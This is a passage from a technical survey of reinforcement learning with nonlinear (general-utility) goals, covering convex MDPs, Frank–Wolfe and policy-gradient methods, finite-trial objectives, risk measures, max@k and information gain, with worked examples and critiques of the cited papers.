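One is a mixture policy, in which the agent follows one of the five policies above, drawn with equal probability at the start of each episode. This leads to room X in 8/15 of episodes and requires no further calculation, but the developer must store every policy, which takes a lot of memory if each is a large neural network.

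The other is to convert the average visit frequencies into one stationary policy, using the division from the first section. If policies 3 and 5 reach room X by action a1, the average frequencies of a1, a2 and a3 are 7/15, 1/15 and 7/15. These are also the action probabilities, because every episode visits the start state exactly once. The division needs the average frequency of every state-action pair, so it is practical mainly in small problems or with a good model of the environment.

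A variant called fully corrective Frank–Wolfe chooses the best weights for all the stored policies in every round instead of weighting them equally. In the two-room example, it finishes once it has the second policy. It gives the uniform policy a weight of 3/4 and the policy that always goes to Y a weight of 1/4, which sends 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of episodes to X. For smooth goals that curve enough everywhere, the variant's error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. Zahavy and colleagues show that one of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms from 2004 is the same method. This would explain why it converged faster than their other algorithm, which is essentially plain Frank–Wolfe.

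The pseudo-reward also bounds how much improvement remains. A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so the best achievable value is at most the current value plus the largest gain any policy could make under the current pseudo-reward. Lin and colleagues use this bound to decide when a solution is accurate enough to serve as a benchmark. For the average after five policies, the entropy is 0.691 and the largest gain is 0.071, so the maximum entropy can't exceed 0.762. The true maximum is 0.693, so the bound is loose here, but calculating the bound doesn't require knowing the best policy.

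### Following the gradient of the goal

Frank–Wolfe with best response solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Policy-gradient methods instead change the policy slightly and then recompute the pseudo-reward. Kumar and colleagues proved the necessary theorem in 2022, and Lin and colleagues restate it for episodes of fixed length. Let F be a concave goal to maximise, and let R(s, a) be its derivative with respect to d(s, a). Leaving out the step number, the theorem is

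∂F/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected total of R from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. For an ordinary reward this is the standard policy gradient theorem. The general version follows from the chain rule, because a small change in the policy changes F by the sum of R(s, a) times the change in each visit frequency. The same small change would have the same effect on expected reward if R were a fixed reward.

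As shown earlier, the policy gradient has a second term when an episode's score depends on the policy. Using the derivative of F as a pseudo-reward accounts for that term. For example, if the goal is to maximise −Σ d(s)², each visit to s contributes −d(s). The pseudo-reward is twice that, −2d(s), because an extra visit to s also lowers the value of every other visit to s.

Lin and colleagues use a version called natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The step size η controls how far the policy moves. In the two-room example, a step with η = 1 goes from the uniform policy straight to the optimum (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). With η = 0.5, the share of episodes ending in Y rises from 0.333 to 0.414, then to 0.457, and on towards one half. The latest policy itself converges, unlike in Frank–Wolfe. But if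 η is above 2, the policy overshoots by more each time, and if η is extremely large, the learner again switches completely from one room to the other.

Gradient methods can get stuck because the goal usually isn't concave in the policy's probabilities. For example, if an agent gets a reward of 1 only for going through two doors in a row, and it goes through them with probabilities p and q, its expected reward is pq. This is 0 if both probabilities are 0 and 1 if both are 1, but only 1/4 halfway between, where a concave function would be at least 1/2. At p = q = 0 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method that starts there stays at the worst policy.

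The goal is still concave in the visit frequencies, and earlier we saw that Fatkhullin and colleagues used this hidden convexity to rule out bad stopping points under certain conditions. Lin and colleagues use it through the tangent inequality

F(d\*) − F(d) ≤ Σ R(s, a) [d\*(s, a) − d(s, a)]

The right-hand side is the difference in expected pseudo-reward between the best policy and the current one. An algorithm with low regret on a changing sequence of ordinary rewards therefore also has low regret on the nonlinear goal. The paper's algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions whose consequences it has rarely observed, to avoid getting stuck at unvisited states. The final guarantee applies to the mixture of all policies from training, though the latest policy may also be good.

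### Estimating the visit frequencies

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward at each step. But the agent has to calculate a pseudo-reward from the current policy's visit frequencies, which it doesn't know. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it has 10,000 frequencies to estimate, and they change after every policy update.

How much an estimation error changes the reward depends on the goal. Suppose the true frequency of a state is 0.001 and the agent's estimate is 0.002. The reward for that state is then wrong by 0.002 if the goal is to match an expert by squared distance, but by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 if the goal is to maximise entropy. The entropy reward is therefore most sensitive to errors at rarely visited states, where the agent has the least data.

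The simplest approach is to run each new policy for many episodes and count its visits. The agent can't include visits made under earlier policies in this count, but it can still use those episodes to estimate the environment's transition probabilities, which don't depend on the policy. Zahavy and colleagues suggest learning a model of the transitions from all past data and using it to calculate the current policy's visit frequencies.

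Lin and colleagues develop this idea for environments with too many states to list. They assume that the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. All the frequencies at one step then follow from M, the policy and the average of φ at the step before. With 50 features, the agent has to estimate 50 averages for each step instead of a frequency for every state-action pair.

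Their on-policy algorithm estimates these averages from new episodes after every update. Their off-policy algorithm runs only one new episode per update and keeps all the old ones. To find the average features at step h, it works backwards from that step. It calculates the expected features in each state under the current policy, then uses recorded transitions to predict these values from the state and action one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the start of the episode. The predictions use the current policy's action probabilities, so the transitions can come from other policies. Their third algorithm covers linear MDPs, in which ψ is also unknown, and stores estimates only for states it has reached.

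GAIL trains a classifier to tell the agent's visits from an expert's, instead of estimating the frequencies separately. If the agent spends 30% of its time in a state and the expert 10%, the best possible classifier assigns a probability of 0.75 to a visit there being the agent's. The reward is minus the logarithm of that probability, 0.288. With the shares reversed, the probability is 0.25 and the reward is 1.386, so the agent has an incentive to visit states that the expert visits more often than it does. This approach works with large neural networks, but an inaccurate classifier gives inaccurate rewards.

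### How much data the guarantees require

Researchers compare these methods by how the number of episodes or samples grows as the permitted error ε shrinks.

| Method | Data needed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, Hazan and colleagues | 1/ε³ | approximate solution in each round |
| Approximate best response, Zahavy and colleagues | 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ | cost player knows the true visit frequencies |
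| Single updates with UCRL2, Zahavy and colleagues | 1/ε² | cost player knows the true visit frequencies |
| On-policy, Lin and colleagues | 1/ε⁴ | linear structure with known features |
| Off-policy, Lin and colleagues | 1/ε² | the same, and a restricted class of policies |

Halving the error requires four times as much data at a rate of 1/ε², eight times as much at 1/ε³ and sixteen times as much at 1/ε⁴.

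The powers of 1/ε come from multiplying the number of rounds by the samples needed in each. With approximate best response, if the cost player's average regret shrinks like 1/K, which is possible for some goals, about 1/ε rounds are enough. Solving round k to an accuracy of 1/k takes about k² samples, so K rounds take about K³, or 1/ε³. If the regret shrinks only like 1/√K, about 1/ε² rounds are needed and round k takes about k samples, so the total is about K², or 1/ε⁴.

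Zahavy and colleagues obtain 1/ε² by making single updates with UCRL2, an algorithm that plans as though the environment were the most favourable one consistent with its data. But this result excludes the data needed to estimate the visit frequencies. If the agent collects new data to estimate them for every policy, the total goes back up to 1/ε³. Zahavy and colleagues conjectured that reusing old data would reduce it to 1/ε². Lin and colleagues report that Moreno and colleagues achieved this rate in 2025 for environments small enough to list every state, and their own off-policy algorithm achieves it under the linear assumption.

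The on-policy algorithm needs about 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε² new episodes for each, so it needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total. The off-policy algorithm needs one episode per update, but it must keep its policies within a restricted class, so after each update it replaces the new policy with a similar one from that class. This adds a projection error that more data doesn't reduce. The on-policy algorithm's 1/ε⁴ data requirement grows faster as ε shrinks than the 1/ε³ result from 2019, but it doesn't grow with the number of states.

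These results describe growth rates and don't predict how many episodes a real task would need. The on-policy bound also grows with the eighth power of the episode length, which is about 6.6 trillion for 40 steps. It grows with the fourth power of a constant L, which measures how quickly the pseudo-reward changes with the visit frequencies. L is 2 for squared distance to an expert and 1/τ for entropy, where τ is the small constant that Lin and colleagues add to each frequency. Their experiments use τ = 10⁻⁸, so L⁴ alone is 10³², far more episodes than anyone could run. The theorem therefore can't explain why their algorithm works on the entropy goal with much less data.

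### Experiments on grids

Lin and colleagues tested their algorithms on small grids with episodes of 40 steps. Two of the tasks used four connected rooms with 104 free cells, and the agent always started in one corner. In the first task, it had to maximise the entropy of its visits. In the second, it had to end in each of the other three corners equally often. The score for the second task was minus the sum of (1 − share)² over the three corners, where share is the fraction of episodes that end in a given corner. An even split therefore scores −1.33, and always ending in the same corner scores −2. In the third task, on an empty nine-by-nine grid, the agent's final positions had to form a heart-shaped distribution.

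Both algorithms learned to do roughly what each goal required in 1,000 updates. The on-policy algorithm improved faster per update, but it used 2,000 episodes for each update, while the off-policy algorithm used one. Both algorithms were then given 50,000 episodes on the entropy and corner tasks. On both tasks, the off-policy algorithm had lower final average regret than every on-policy version tested, which used between 10 and 5,000 episodes per update.

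This is good evidence that reusing old episodes saves data on these tasks, although the researchers didn't tune the other settings separately for each batch size. It is much weaker evidence about large environments. The features came from the true transition probabilities, which a designer wouldn't normally know, and the main comparisons used as many features as free cells. The experiments also didn't include methods from other research groups.

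Zahavy and colleagues tested a deep learning agent called Impala on Deep Sea, a task in which only one exact sequence of actions earns a positive reward. They ran it with and without a requirement that the entropy of the agent's visits be at least half of the maximum possible. Ordinary Impala did poorly, while the version with the requirement did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, a method designed for difficult exploration. Their theory doesn't predict this result, because it assumes that the policy player can solve the reinforcement learning problem in each round. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept, with a basic agent and no tuning.

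### Allowing for a mistaken goal

All of these methods assume that the designer has written down the right goal. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the goal vary within a set of plausible alternatives and look for the policy with the lowest cost in the worst case:

min over policies, max over ξ, of f_ξ(d)

Here ξ stands for the uncertain part of the goal. This is again a game, but the second player's choice of ξ changes the goal itself. The cost player described earlier only rewrites a known goal in a more convenient form.

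Their first algorithm repeatedly searches for the worst ξ and adjusts the policy to reduce the resulting cost. They prove that it approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the cost is strongly concave in ξ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee the best policy, as in the two-door example. In small problems with a known model, they optimise the visit frequencies directly and obtain a global guarantee.

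Strong concavity can fail in realistic cases. For example, a designer might measure exploration by how much certain features, such as speed and distance, vary across an agent's visits, but the deployed system might use somewhat different features. Liu and colleagues show that allowing for this difference makes the worst-case search non-concave, so it can cycle. Their second algorithm penalises moving far from a recent point and computes a look-ahead step before each update. It also approaches a point with zero gradient, but the proof assumes that the updates never point away from some common solution, which is hard to check in practice.

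The first experiment used the first algorithm to train Pythia-70m, a small language model, to give more helpful answers while limiting a safety cost. The objective fell steadily and then levelled off. But this objective is linear in both the visit frequencies and ξ, so the experiment tests neither a distribution-level goal nor the strongly concave case in the theorem. The second algorithm also converged in a small artificial MDP, on the exploration goal with uncertain features. Both experiments measured whether training converged, but not whether the policies perform better when the goal turns out to be wrong.

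### In what sense reward is enough

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, by Zahavy and colleagues, proves that some convex goals have no equivalent fixed reward. Reward is still enough in the sense that any method that solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems can serve as the policy player and so help to solve a convex MDP. Developers can therefore keep the reinforcement learning software that already works best in their field and add a program that calculates the pseudo-rewards.

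The proof fully supports this claim when the policy player solves each round's problem to high accuracy. For single updates, Zahavy and colleagues prove the claim for UCRL2 and conjecture that it holds for other algorithms. The goal must also be convex, and the usual goals for discovering distinct skills are not.

Reward alone does not specify the goal. In the two-room run, the reward for the fourth policy favours room Y and the reward for the fifth favours room X, but you can't infer from either one alone that the designer wants an even split. The function f specifies that goal, and the designer has to choose it. The cost player needs f and a record of earlier policies' visits, and with Frank–Wolfe someone has to combine the policies at the end. The result is therefore compatible with the objections to the reward hypothesis, which concern whether a reward can express the goal.

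## Goals judged on a few runs or on the best of several

The methods in the last section optimise functions of a policy's expected visit frequencies, which are averages over infinitely many episodes. In many applications, only a few episodes count. Mutti and colleagues give the example of a trading strategy that an investor can train on many simulated runs but deploys only once. For a nonlinear goal, the best policy for one episode can differ from the best policy for infinitely many, and the single-episode policy may need memory.

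### Equal visit frequencies with different scores

Let dₙ be the visit frequencies observed in a batch of n episodes, and d their expected value. If the goal is linear, the average score of a batch is

E[Σ r(s, a) dₙ(s, a)] = Σ r(s, a) E[dₙ(s, a)] = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

so the number of episodes makes no difference. With a nonlinear goal, we can't move the average inside the function, and Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error:

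- For a concave goal F, such as entropy, E[F(dₙ)] ≤ F(d).
- For a convex goal f, such as squared distance or KL divergence, E[f(dₙ)] ≥ f(d).

Designers maximise concave goals and minimise convex ones, so on average a batch scores no better than the expected frequencies would, and usually scores worse. Mutti and colleagues give only the inequality for convex goals, although they frame the problem as maximisation; for entropy, which is concave, the inequality is reversed.

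In the two-room example, the average entropy of two independent episodes was 0.347 instead of 0.693. Earlier, this gap was an error in estimating the goal. But if a robot will make exactly two trips and the designer wants it to see both rooms, 0.347 is the true score of choosing rooms at random, and another policy can score higher.

| How the robot chooses | Expected share of Y | Average entropy of two trips |
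|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and go to the same room twice | 1/2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin before each trip | 1/2 | 0.347 |
| Toss a coin before the first trip, then switch | 1/2 | 0.693 |

All three policies have the same expected visit frequencies, so every function of those frequencies has the same value for all three. This affects the Frank–Wolfe method, whose result is a mixture of stored policies. If one stored policy spends the whole episode in room X and the other spends it in room Y, the mixture covers both rooms evenly on average but only one room in any given episode.

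Whether a policy meets a safety limit can also depend on how many episodes are judged together. It doesn't for a linear limit on expected cost. But suppose the robot may enter room Y on at most half of its trips, and this must hold for every pair of trips. If the robot tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to enter, it has a 25% chance of entering on both trips of a pair and breaking the limit.

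To switch rooms, the robot could go to X on the first trip and Y on the second, which requires knowing only which trip it is on. Remembering the result of the first trip becomes useful when the environment is random. Suppose the door to room Y jams 10% of the time, and the robot then ends up in X. With the fixed plan, the robot sees both rooms with probability 0.9, for an average entropy of 0.624. If it instead tries Y first and remembers the result, it can go to X if it succeeded and try Y again if it didn't. It then sees both rooms with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, for an average entropy of 0.686.

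It also matters whether the episodes happen one after another. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) shows that episodes in sequence, or in parallel with perfect communication, are equivalent to a single longer episode. Parallel episodes without communication are a different problem, in which the best policy generally has to randomise. Two robots that run the same policy in parallel without communicating can do no better than 0.347. If the designer can give them different policies, sending one robot to each room solves the problem.

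### How quickly the difference shrinks

Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from using the policy that is best for infinitely many episodes when only n of them count. With confidence 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S ln(4T/δ)/n)

for S states and episodes of T steps. The constant L limits how fast the goal can change with the visit frequencies. The bound shrinks like 1/√n.

The bound is far too loose to predict the loss in a small problem. For three states, six steps, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and one episode, the bound is 146, although the entropy over three states can't exceed 1.099. It falls below 0.1 only after about 2.1 million episodes. In the two-room example, ten independent even choices have an average entropy of 0.640, only 0.053 below the maximum. Entropy's slope is also unlimited near zero frequency, so it has no finite L and the theorem covers only smoothed versions of it. Mutti and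 colleagues acknowledge that an upper bound doesn't show that the loss is large in any particular problem, and they rely on experiments to show that.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the difference between few and many runs does not, in general, disappear when each run goes on forever, contrary to an earlier suggestion. In their example, the agent makes one choice in the start state and then stays in one of two rooms forever. The goal is to minimise the sum of the squared visit frequencies, which favours even visits. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of choosing each room, the expected frequencies are 0.1 for the start state and 0.45 for each room, so the sum of squares is 0.415. But in any single run, the frequencies are 0.1 for the start state, 0.9 for the chosen room and 0 for the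 other, so the sum is 0.82.

For goals that curve by at least a minimum amount everywhere, Santos and colleagues prove that the gap is at least a constant times V/K, where V is the total variance of the observed frequencies and K is the number of runs. For the sum of squares, the gap is exactly V/K, which in the example is 0.405 for one run and 0.0405 for ten.

A longer run isn't enough, partly because discounting gives the first few steps the same weight however long the run continues, so chance events in those steps never average out. With long-run average frequencies, a single endless run is enough if a stationary policy always ends up circulating in the same set of states, but not if the agent can get stuck in different places, as in this example.

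### Treating the batch as one long episode

The larger MDP described earlier, in which each state is the complete record of the episode so far, can exactly represent the goal of a high score in each single episode, although it couldn't reproduce the entropy of the average frequencies. It can also represent a goal scored on a batch of several episodes run in sequence, if each state records the whole batch so far.

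The usual results for fixed rewards then apply to the larger problem, so at least one best policy is deterministic, although it may depend on the history. The best policy without memory generally has to randomise, and Mutti and colleagues (2023) prove that this randomisation lowers the single-episode score. A stationary randomised policy is therefore not enough here, although it is enough for goals on expected discounted visit frequencies.

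The larger problem is difficult because of its size. We can shrink it by tracking only how often the agent visited each state, because entropy and matching goals don't depend on the order of visits. For ten states and twenty steps, there are about 10 million possible sets of counts, compared with over 10²⁰ histories. But the number of possible sets still grows quickly with the number of states.

In the 2023 paper, Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best single-episode policy is NP-hard even when the environment is known, so an efficient general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. For example, in a building with S rooms and deterministic doors, an agent whose episode lasts S steps reaches the maximum entropy, ln S, only by visiting every room exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard.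 With infinitely many episodes, the agent can combine many imperfect routes, and convex optimisation finds the right proportions efficiently.

The problem remains hard even if a slightly worse policy is acceptable. A route that misses a room must visit another one twice, which lowers the entropy by at least (2 ln 2)/S, or 0.139 for ten rooms. An efficient method that came within half that amount of the best achievable entropy would therefore also determine whether a perfect route exists.

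Learning the environment is less of an obstacle. Mutti and colleagues show that if the goal is a weighted sum of known features, the learner's total shortfall over N episodes can grow as slowly as √N, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. However, the result assumes a planner that solves the NP-hard problem exactly. They suggest using approximate methods for partially observed problems, because an agent that sees only its current state doesn't see the full record in the larger MDP.

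Their experiments compare the best policy for a single episode with the best policy for infinitely many, over 1,000 runs of three small tasks.

| Task | Steps | Goal | Result of the single-episode policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, three states | 6 | state entropy | maximum entropy, ln 3 ≈ 1.099, in every episode |
| Imitation | 12 | KL divergence from an expert with shares of 1/3 and 2/3 | exact match, divergence 0, in every episode |
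| Investment | 5 | average return in the worst 40% of episodes | significantly better than the infinite-episode policy |

In the exploration task, the policy with memory visits each state twice, while the policy for infinitely many episodes randomises in all three states and so sometimes visits them unevenly. In the imitation task, an exact match requires four visits to one state and eight to the other. An agent that chose between the two states independently at each step, with the right probabilities, would produce those counts in only 24% of episodes. In the investment task, the agent can choose between risky and safe assets, and under the better policy its choices depend on how its earlier investments turned out.

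The experiments show that the gap can be large enough to matter in exploration, imitation and risk-averse tasks. We can't infer from them how common large gaps are, because Mutti and colleagues chose very simple tasks and tested only single episodes, where the gap should be greatest.

### Risk and accumulated reward

As shown earlier, visit frequencies don't determine conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes. Adding the total reward so far to the state solves this problem. Let G be the return and z a threshold. Then

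CVaR = max over z of [z − E[max(z − G, 0)]/α]

The quantity inside the expectation is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the threshold z. For a fixed z, the agent minimises the expected shortfall. The shortfall in each episode depends only on the total reward, so if the state includes the reward accumulated so far, the shortfall can serve as a fixed penalty at the last step. The designer repeats this for different values of z and keeps the best.

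A small example shows why the agent needs to know its total reward so far. Its first reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The goal is to maximise the average return in the worst half of episodes. Any policy that ignores the first reward, even a randomised one, scores 1. The best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the safe reward after a 2. Its return is 0 in a quarter of episodes and 3 in the rest, so the worst half averages 1.5.

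The best threshold here is z = 3. After a first reward of 0, the agent needs 3 more, and the expected shortfall is 2 if it plays safe and 1.5 if it gambles. After a first reward of 2, it needs 1 more, so playing safe leaves no shortfall. The overall expected shortfall is 0.75, and the formula gives 3 − 0.75/0.5 = 1.5.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea into a general method. They call the running total the stock, and update it by

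new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock on the same scale as future rewards. The designer chooses the initial stock. In the example, where γ = 1, an initial stock of −3 becomes −3 or −1 after the first reward, which gives the agent the information it needs.

Ordinary dynamic programming stores the expected future return for each state. The distributional version stores the whole probability distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock, and chooses the action whose distribution is best for the goal. Without stock, it can optimise only goals that ordinary dynamic programming can also optimise, but Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that when both use stock, it can optimise some goals that ordinary dynamic programming can't. They use it with stock to optimise conditional value at risk, keep several quantities near target levels, and trade off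 expected return against broken constraints.

The researchers combined the method with a deep learning agent and tested it on small grids and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, one trained agent could obtain a range of specific scores, depending on the initial stock they gave it. The agent optimises expected utilities, which are averages of some function of the return, so the experiments cover a narrower class of goals than the theory.

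An agent never needs to randomise to optimise conditional value at risk, even though this measure is nonlinear in the distribution of returns. The measure is a maximum over thresholds of linear goals, so a random mixture of policies can't score higher than the best policy in the mixture. Entropy is concave, so a mixture can score higher than every policy in it.

Another definition of risk avoids adding anything to the state. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, build on earlier work that applies conditional value at risk to single-step rewards, weighted by the policy's visit frequencies. For a fixed threshold z, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

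z − max(z − r(s, a), 0)/α

Lee and colleagues extend this to risk limits on other quantities, and their method can use existing reinforcement learning software for the policy updates.

But this goal penalises bad steps equally whether or not they fall in the same episode. In the earlier example of two moves with rewards of 0 or 1, the worst half of episodes earned more on average when the policy tossed a coin before each move than when it tossed once and repeated the choice. Under the single-step definition, both policies score 0, because half of their steps earn nothing. The single-step goal is reasonable when each bad step does harm on its own, as with repeated exposure to a hazard, but it is wrong for an investor who cares about the final balance.

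### The best of k attempts

Developers often let a language model attempt a hard problem several times and count only the best result. The expected highest return of k attempts is called max@k. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, max@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, which is called pass@k.

A policy that does well on one attempt can do poorly when the best of several attempts counts. Suppose the correct answer to an ambiguous question is A in 60% of cases and B in the rest. The best policy for a single attempt always answers A and succeeds 60% of the time. A second attempt doesn't help, because the policy gives the same answer again. Choosing A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, independently on each attempt, raises pass@2 (the probability that at least one of two attempts is correct) to 0.76. Answering A and then B raises it to 1.

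Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that makes its attempts in sequence, each from the same starting state, and remembers earlier ones. In their first example, the agent has two attempts. A safe action gives a reward of 1/2 but fails with a small probability, here 0.1, and a risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. A failed action gives no reward.

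| Policy | Expected best return |
|---|---|
| Risky twice | 0.4375 |
| Safe twice | 0.495 |
| One of each, fixed in advance | 0.5875 |
| Safe first, then risky if it paid and safe again if it failed | 0.6075 |

In the last row, the first attempt gives a reward of 1/2 with probability 0.9. The agent then takes the risky action, because it keeps the 1/2 even if the second attempt fails, and the expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the first attempt fails, the agent takes the safe action, which has an expected value of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the risky one. The total is 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075. The expanded formula in the paper has a small algebraic error and would give 0.6025, but the policy with memory is better with either value.

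The advantage in this example is about 3%, but Poiani and colleagues prove that it can approach at least 24% when the number of attempts K is large. In their construction, the safe action gives a reward of 1/K with probability 1/K, and the risky action gives 1/2 with probability 1/K². For 100 attempts, that is 0.01 with probability 0.01, or 0.5 with probability 0.0001. An agent without memory has to decide in advance how to divide its attempts. Its best split is about 69 safe and 31 risky, for an expected best return of 0.0065. An agent with memory plays safe until it first succeeds and then switches to the risky action, which gives 0.0081. This is a constructed case with very rare rewards, so it shows that such an advantage is possible but not that developers should expect it.

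Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent needs to know only the current state, the best return from earlier attempts, the total reward so far in the current attempt, and which attempt and step it is on, rather than its full history. The total reward so far is the same running total used for conditional value at risk. The agent needs both this total and the earlier best. Suppose each attempt begins with a random reward of 0 or 1, followed by a safe or risky choice. The right choice depends on both the earlier best and the reward at the start of the current attempt.

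Even so, the number of possible totals can be very large. If the agent can earn either 0 or 2^(−h) at step h, there are over a million possible totals after twenty steps. Rounding each reward to a grid with spacing κ reduces this number. For attempts of H steps, the resulting policy loses at most 2κH, and the computing time grows only polynomially. With twenty steps and κ = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04, on a return that can be as high as 20.

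Exact planning for max@k is NP-hard, even with two attempts. Poiani and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. But their hard cases involve exponentially small differences in value, so rounding avoids the difficulty in practice. Max@k is therefore easier than single-episode entropy, for which a good approximation can be as hard to find as the exact answer.

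Learning to within an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to K/ε², compared with 1/ε² for expected return, and both also grow with the size of the problem. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities near 1/K that differ by about ε/K. Over K attempts, choosing the worse action lowers the objective by about ε. One sample provides about (ε/K)²/(1/K) = ε²/K nats of information, so telling the actions apart takes about K/ε² samples. For K = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000. Poiani and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this rate when ε is small. Both results assume a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action, so they leave out the extra samples needed for exploration.

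Poiani and colleagues conclude that sampling several independent answers, as many recent methods for reasoning models do, is worse than letting later attempts learn from earlier ones. The theory supports this when the agent can see the score of each attempt before the next begins, as in a programming task with visible tests. If the developer learns the scores only at the end, or needs all the answers at once, the agent can't adapt to its earlier results.

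### Scoring a set of attempts together

A designer can also reward variety directly. The policy produces n independent trajectories, and a function f scores the whole set. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) call this set reinforcement learning, but only when the goal can't be rewritten as the average score of single trajectories. The same test earlier separated goals that memory can repair from those it can't.

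The polychromic objective is the average return of a set of trajectories multiplied by the set's diversity. Diversity is the share of trajectories that are distinct, for example by passing through different rooms, and it is zero if they are all the same. A set therefore scores well only if it contains both success and variety.

For a fixed n, the expected score is a polynomial in the trajectory probabilities, so one set of n trajectories gives an unbiased estimate of it. Entropy, by contrast, has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of episodes. The policy gradient is also easy to estimate. The learner subtracts the average set score from the current set's score and adjusts the probability of every trajectory in the set by the same factor. An unsuccessful trajectory can therefore become more likely if it made a good set more varied.

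This can push the policy too far towards variety. Suppose only room Y earns a reward in the two-room example, and each set contains four episodes. If y is the probability of going to Y, the expected score is (y − y⁴)/2, which is highest at y = 0.63. The best policy under this objective therefore goes to the unrewarded room 37% of the time. Hamid and colleagues prove a general version of this effect and treat it as a benefit, because it stops the policy from concentrating on one successful action. That makes sense if there are other successful actions to find, but if only one works, the objective permanently lowers the success rate.

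Hamid and colleagues built the objective into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They fine-tuned agents on grid-world tasks with instructions such as fetching an object, using 50 layouts per task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | PPO | REINFORCE with exploration bonus | Polychromic PPO |
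|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 46.2 | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 33.4 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 32.2 | 47.8 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method, and its bonus favours actions that the agent has rarely tried. Polychromic PPO was clearly better on three tasks and about equal on the other two. The difference was clearer when the agents had many attempts at each layout. Fine-tuning with ordinary PPO or REINFORCE raised agents' success rate on a single attempt, but they solved fewer layouts than before when given many attempts. Agents fine-tuned with polychromic PPO solved at least as many layouts as before at almost every number of attempts. Their share of layouts solved kept rising until about 80 attempts, compared with about 20 for the other methods.

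In another task, finding triangles in a graph, polychromic PPO found more distinct triangles than PPO but gave slightly fewer valid answers. The two-room calculation predicts this kind of tradeoff.

These results are good evidence for the whole method on small tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective. Polychromic PPO also collects data differently, by returning to selected states and running eight new trajectories from each. Those extra trajectories could improve learning on their own. They also require resetting the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a grid world but often impossible with a physical robot.

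## Mutual-information goals: learning about the world and finding distinct skills

Exploration can mean learning about an environment as well as visiting all of it, and a designer may want distinct skills as well as varied attempts. Researchers express information gain, skill discovery and a related goal called empowerment as mutual information, but each uses a different pair of variables and so needs a different method. Dynamic programming can handle information gain if the agent's belief is part of the state. Skill discovery maximises a convex function, whereas convex MDPs minimise one, so the guarantees for convex MDPs don't apply. Empowerment requires solving a separate optimisation problem in every state.

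### Information gain as a reward on beliefs

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. Its belief is the list of probabilities it assigns to them. Information gain is the mutual information between the true world W and the observations O₁, O₂ and so on. By the chain rule,

I(W; O₁, O₂) = I(W; O₁) + I(W; O₂|O₁)

The first term is the average drop in the belief's entropy at the first step, and the second is the average further drop at the second step. Over a whole run, these drops add up to the entropy of the initial belief minus the average entropy of the final belief.

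For example, a machine is equally likely to be type A or type B, and a test identifies the type correctly 90% of the time. As with the sensor that reported a hidden coin toss, the first test provides 0.368 nats of information and leaves an entropy of 0.325. The second test agrees with the first with probability 0.82, which raises the probability of the likelier type to 0.988 and leaves an entropy of 0.066. If they disagree, the two results cancel out and the entropy returns to 0.693. The average entropy after both tests is 0.179, so the second test provides 0.146 nats and the two together provide 0.514.

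| Probability of the likelier type | Expected gain from one more test |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 |
| 0.988 | 0.021 |

The reward for the same test changes each time it is run, so no single fixed reward is correct. But if the state includes the belief, each row of the table gives a fixed reward and the Bellman equation applies. If each test carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should run the test when its belief is 0.5 or 0.9, but stop at 0.988, because the remaining uncertainty is only 0.066 nats, less than the penalty.

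This works because the agent can compute its belief from the current run alone. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each world depends on how likely the observations are in that world. The policy's action probabilities are the same in every world, so they cancel. Room entropy, in contrast, depends on how often the agent visits each room across episodes, so the enlarged state had to contain that whole distribution.

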